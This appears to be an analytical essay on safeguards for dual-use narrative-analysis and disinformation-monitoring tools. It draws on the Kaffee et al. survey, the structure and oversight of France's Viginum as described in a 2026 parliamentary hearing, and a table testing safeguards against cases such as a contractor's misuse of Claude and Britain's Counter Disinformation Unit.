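Many of these choices begin with the people who publish the methods. Kaffee and colleagues advertised their 2022 survey of language-technology researchers on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of 256 participants, 48 finished the 23-question survey. Most of those 48 worked in universities, and only four were based in Asia or Africa. Although one respondent who finished wrote, "Please don't ruin science," people who worry about misuse probably had more reason to complete the survey.

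| Researchers' answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Dual use is somewhat or very important to their research | 77% |
| They think about it often or always | 46% |
| They feel positive about their institution's support | 37.5% |
| They take no steps to prevent misuse | 31.8% |
| They choose tasks that seem hard to misuse | 22.7% |

The last of these was the most common precaution. It's hard to apply to narrative analysis because tracking a vaccine rumour and tracking criticism of a minister are the same task with different labels. Respondents also thought most about misuse while planning and writing, and less after publication, when a police force could find the code.

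The researchers turned the answers into a checklist of eight questions for authors to complete with their papers. Five are about the work itself, including whether anyone could use it for surveillance, oppression or manipulation. The other three are about whether the authors used available resources to limit misuse, had relevant ethics training, and got an ethics board to review the work for dual use.

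The checklist from Kaffee and colleagues includes questions about surveillance, oppression and manipulation, and an honest developer of a narrative classifier would have to answer yes to all three. It doesn't say what should happen next, so the developer could still publish. Kaffee and colleagues present the checklist as a way to start a conversation, which seems about right. It does make authors write down the intended use, which outsiders can then compare with later uses.

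They also acknowledge Widder and Nafus's criticism that checklists fit the way people build software from separate parts, which lets creators pass on responsibility. Narrative analysis is especially vulnerable to this because different teams make the embedding model, the clustering algorithm and the coordination detector. Each team can truthfully say that its own part has never identified a dissident, even if the combined system has.

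Ethics boards usually consider harm to a study's participants rather than to society, so they may raise few concerns about a classifier. In 2021 Bernstein and colleagues proposed an additional board that would review research proposals for wider harms, such as mass surveillance by an authoritarian government. In a trial, the reviews influenced the researchers' proposals. Reviewing a proposal is better than reviewing a finished paper because the researchers can still change the design. But the board wouldn't cover a contractor working for a security bureau, who doesn't submit research proposals to a university.

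Some people would go further and restrict the research itself. Marchant and Pope, whom Kaffee and colleagues cite, object that countries rarely agree on such bans, that nobody can reliably predict which results will prove harmful, and that officials could use the bans to serve their own narrow interests. The last objection is especially strong for narrative analysis, because a government that could ban this research might first ban studies of its own propaganda.

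### Open or restricted release?

A milder option is to publish the paper but restrict access to the model or the data. Some of the survey's respondents already did this, although Kaffee and colleagues point out that it can also shut out legitimate users. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on what the researchers withhold.

The argument for restricting data about people is strong. A file that links thousands of accounts to their estimated politics is close to a target list, and its makers can't recall it once others have downloaded it. Outside researchers can often still check the results under an agreement that bars them from copying the account names.

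Withholding a classifier achieves much less now that general-purpose models can do the same job. It also prevents outsiders from testing how often the classifier flags diaspora communities or speakers of a dialect. Revilla and colleagues' decision to publish their code alongside their warning is therefore easier to defend than it looks.

As a technical alternative, Henderson and colleagues (2023) have tried building resistance to particular harmful tasks into a language model. This could help if the harmful task were clearly different from the permitted ones. In narrative analysis, however, harmful and permitted tasks may differ only in the government named in the label, so blocking the harmful task would probably also make the model worse at the permitted one.

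Researchers can also build tools that are less useful for surveillance. In 2025, for example, Viginum published the code of two tools for detecting AI-generated material. Such tools sort content by how it was made rather than by its stance on the government, so they're a poor way to find critics.

### What may Viginum collect?

A government can restrict its own conduct more firmly than a software designer can. France created Viginum by decree in July 2021 and placed it under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister. Viginum had 56 staff at the end of 2024.

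Viginum's *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025) sets out four conditions for "foreign digital interference". The campaign must threaten the nation's fundamental interests, its content must be clearly inaccurate or misleading, that content must be spread artificially on a large scale, and a foreign state or organisation must be involved. The journalist's post about the fuel depot would meet none of these conditions. A French trade union that asked all its members to post the same exaggerated claim would fail to meet at least the last one.

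These conditions exclude some powerful speakers. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2026) records an April 2026 hearing with Nicolas Roche, who heads the General Secretariat, and Marc-Antoine Brillant, who heads Viginum. Roche said that accounts in the American MAGA movement mostly fall outside the definition because they don't hide who they are, and that an account with 60 million followers has no need to. A Green deputy asked why France had no observatory for open influence as well, in effect requesting much wider monitoring.

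A second decree, from December 2021, limits the data. The table gives the original rules and the changes that Roche described.

| | 2021 rules | Change in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Only those with over 5 million monthly visitors in France, on a public list of 16 | Visitor threshold removed |
| Content | Public posts only, with no closed groups or private messages | None mentioned |
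| Retention | Four months at most | Slightly longer |
| Biometrics | No facial recognition or voice identification | None mentioned |
| Ethics committee | Receives all analysis notes and publishes an annual report | Also supervises daily work and gives a public opinion on Viginum's annual report |

Roche gave practical reasons for both relaxations. Some campaigns start on very small platforms, and foreign operators build networks that last for years, so analysts need to retain technical details for longer. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, and the Conseil d'État, its highest administrative court, accepted the removal of the threshold.

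The reasons for the change are good, but the new protection is weaker than the one it replaced. Anyone can check whether a platform has 5 million visitors, whereas the new protection depends on how hard a committee works and what it is willing to say. Roche also said that the service needed access to more "closed" platforms. If that included private groups, it would remove one of the main differences between Viginum and an intelligence service.

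The change also shows how an owner can remove a legal safeguard. The government made these rules by decree, so it could alter them without a parliamentary vote, though it had to consult outside bodies and publish the result. The British unit's limits were weaker still, because they were in an internal policy that the public saw only after a campaign group obtained it.

### Foreign campaigns and French posts

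Roche described the foreign-only mandate as protection against mass surveillance of what the French say to each other about themselves. The mandate works better as a limit on what Viginum may denounce than on what it may read, because analysts usually have to start collecting posts before they know who is behind a suspicious campaign.

By its own count, Viginum detected 259 "inauthentic phenomena" in 2024 and linked 174 of them to foreign interference. The other 85, about a third, may include foreign campaigns that analysts couldn't trace, but some were probably French. The short retention period matters most for the people caught up in those cases.

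The requirement that content be inaccurate or misleading is also loose, because analysts must decide when a true story has become misleading. Brillant told the deputies that about 80% of the material is true but exploited, and that only 20% of operations involve invention. The other conditions make that judgement less dangerous, because a true story from a genuine French account doesn't count as foreign interference.

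### Keeping analysts away from police and censors

Viginum uses only open sources and isn't an intelligence service. According to Brillant, its job ends once it has collected enough clues to describe a foreign operation. Intelligence services look for proof of who ordered it, and ministers decide how to respond. Viginum can report fake accounts and websites, but the platforms and the French domain registry make their own checks before closing anything. If somebody challenges an election result, a judge decides whether a campaign distorted the vote.

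Under this arrangement, a mistaken analyst can't arrest anyone or delete a post. But the separation is incomplete, because Viginum gives expert help to the media regulator, Arcom, and Viginum's parent body contributes technical evidence to criminal investigations in Paris. In January 2026 the justice minister sent prosecutors two circulars about information manipulation, and Roche thinks France could be "much more aggressive" in taking such cases to court. If more cases go to court, an analyst's flag could more often lead to a prosecution.

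Platforms may also defer to a government's referral even when the final decision is theirs. Roche said platforms cooperated better during the March 2026 municipal elections than at other times, and thought the promise of a weekly public bulletin had probably helped. That pressure is useful when the accounts are fake, but platforms would be under the same pressure to act against a wrongly flagged citizen.

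### Who checks the analysts?

An ethics and scientific committee monitors Viginum and can send it recommendations. At the end of 2024, its eight members included a judge from the Conseil d'État as chair, a former ambassador, a computer scientist, and journalists from *Le Monde* and the news agency AFP. Outsiders like these are more likely than a panel of officials to object.

The committee isn't fully independent, however. It is attached to the same secretariat that runs Viginum, and two of its members held posts at possible users of the service's work, one on Arcom's board and the other as deputy head of the interior ministry's cyber command. Viginum describes the committee's powers and names its members but doesn't give any of its findings, so the committee's own annual report is where it would say if analysts had gone too far.

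The committee's most valuable power is probably its access to every analysis note, because inspectors have to read the notes to find out whether analysts are naming critics. The British regulator's letter about the Counter Disinformation Unit didn't mention anyone reading what that unit's analysts wrote.

Publishing methods and results lets people outside government check the work too. During the municipal elections, France issued a bulletin every Friday, even when there was nothing to report, and had published eleven by the time of the hearing. Officials had found four or five large operations, which affected candidates from many parties. Most reached few people.

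Publication gives hostile operators a chance to adapt, and it has not deterred them. In May 2025 Viginum attributed 77 operations to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian network, and less than a year later Brillant put the total at more than 160. Viginum can evidently still find campaigns under the French rules, but it is less clear whether finding them does much to stop them.

A right to learn that one was flagged is the hardest safeguard to design. France told parties and candidates when a campaign had targeted them, but that notice went to the campaign's victims, not to people wrongly suspected of joining it. Telling every suspect immediately would warn the real operators. Viginum already faces a similar problem, and outside election periods it often lets an operation run so that it can trace the source. A workable rule might be to wait until analysts close the case, then notify anyone named in a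 report who turned out to be genuine.

### What do critics say?

At the hearing, Sylvie Josserand of the far-right National Rally cited a September 2025 Viginum estimate that false information takes up only 0.16% of the time people in France spend on media. She was mainly criticizing the European Commission's plans, and she called Viginum "essential". But if false information takes up so little of people's time, a government needs a better reason to collect large numbers of their posts.

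Roche replied that covert interference and false information aren't the same thing. That is true under the French definition, but it doesn't show that covert interference has much effect. Brillant conceded that there is no reliable way to measure a campaign's impact. He cited a campaign by Azerbaijan-linked accounts in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, as one that probably did have an impact. The posts got only a few dozen views, but he thinks they hardened the positions of some independence leaders.

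Arnaud Le Gall of the left-wing France Unbowed complained that Viginum had quickly attributed an attack on a centrist candidate in Paris to Storm-1516 but hadn't named anyone behind operations against three candidates from his own party. He cited a newspaper report that Israeli companies were responsible, and suggested that France finds it easier to accuse an enemy than a friend.

Brillant answered that his team can link an operation to a known network in six hours but may need two and a half months for a new one. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't easily test it. Roche, a senior official appointed by the government, chaired the network that protected the municipal elections. He accepted that independence was an open question and asked whether the 2027 presidential election needed a more independent body.

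### Would these safeguards have changed the documented cases?

The table below applies the main safeguards to the Chinese contractor who wrote briefings with Claude, the S2T pilot in the Gulf, ICE's licence for Zignal's software, and Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit. No specific ICE search has been made public, so the ICE column covers the harm critics fear, the tracking of immigrants' political speech.

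The entries make the generous assumption that each safeguard stayed in force, so the last row lists the people who could have enforced it. Under this assumption, a mandate limited to covert foreign campaigns does best because it rules out collecting open criticism. But the contractor's clients would have had to impose it on themselves, and they were paying for work it would have ruled out. Britain could adopt such a mandate by law. ICE is a harder case because police have good reasons to investigate crimes that involve no foreign campaign. A rule against recording lawful political speech would suit ICE better.

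| Safeguard | Chinese contractor | S2T pilot | ICE's licence | British unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only, with a minimum group size | Limited: no names, but unwelcome stories still reported | Prevented: no profiles of individuals | Prevented in this tool, but ICE has others | Limited: no names, but criticism still collected |
| No link to identity records | Little effect: many targets were public | Limited: accounts still profiled | Limited: pseudonyms harder to unmask | No effect: known critics used their own names |
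| Short retention | No effect: briefings were daily | Little effect: profiles took one batch of posts | Limited: no long histories | Limited: fewer files, but less evidence too |
| Restricted release of research | No effect: used a commercial model | No effect: used a commercial model | No effect: bought a finished product | Little effect: people could read the posts |
| Mandate for covert foreign campaigns only | Prevented: most targets published openly | Prevented: targets were ordinary users | Prevented, but blocks normal police work too | Prevented: critics spoke openly |
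| Analysts kept apart from police and censors | Limited: no advice on enforcement | Unclear: customer unknown | Prevented: the buyer is an enforcement agency | Limited: no referrals to platforms |
| Logs and reports open to independent inspectors | Revealed, as Anthropic did | Revealed, as Anthropic did | Revealed: searches would be known | Revealed: how often reports named critics |
| Notice to people flagged, with reasons | Revealed: dissidents could take precautions | Revealed: users could protect their accounts | Revealed: immigrants could go to court | Revealed: critics could object sooner |
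| **Who could have enforced it** | Its government clients | The vendor, its customer and exporting states | Congress, courts and inspectors general | Parliament, courts and the data regulator |
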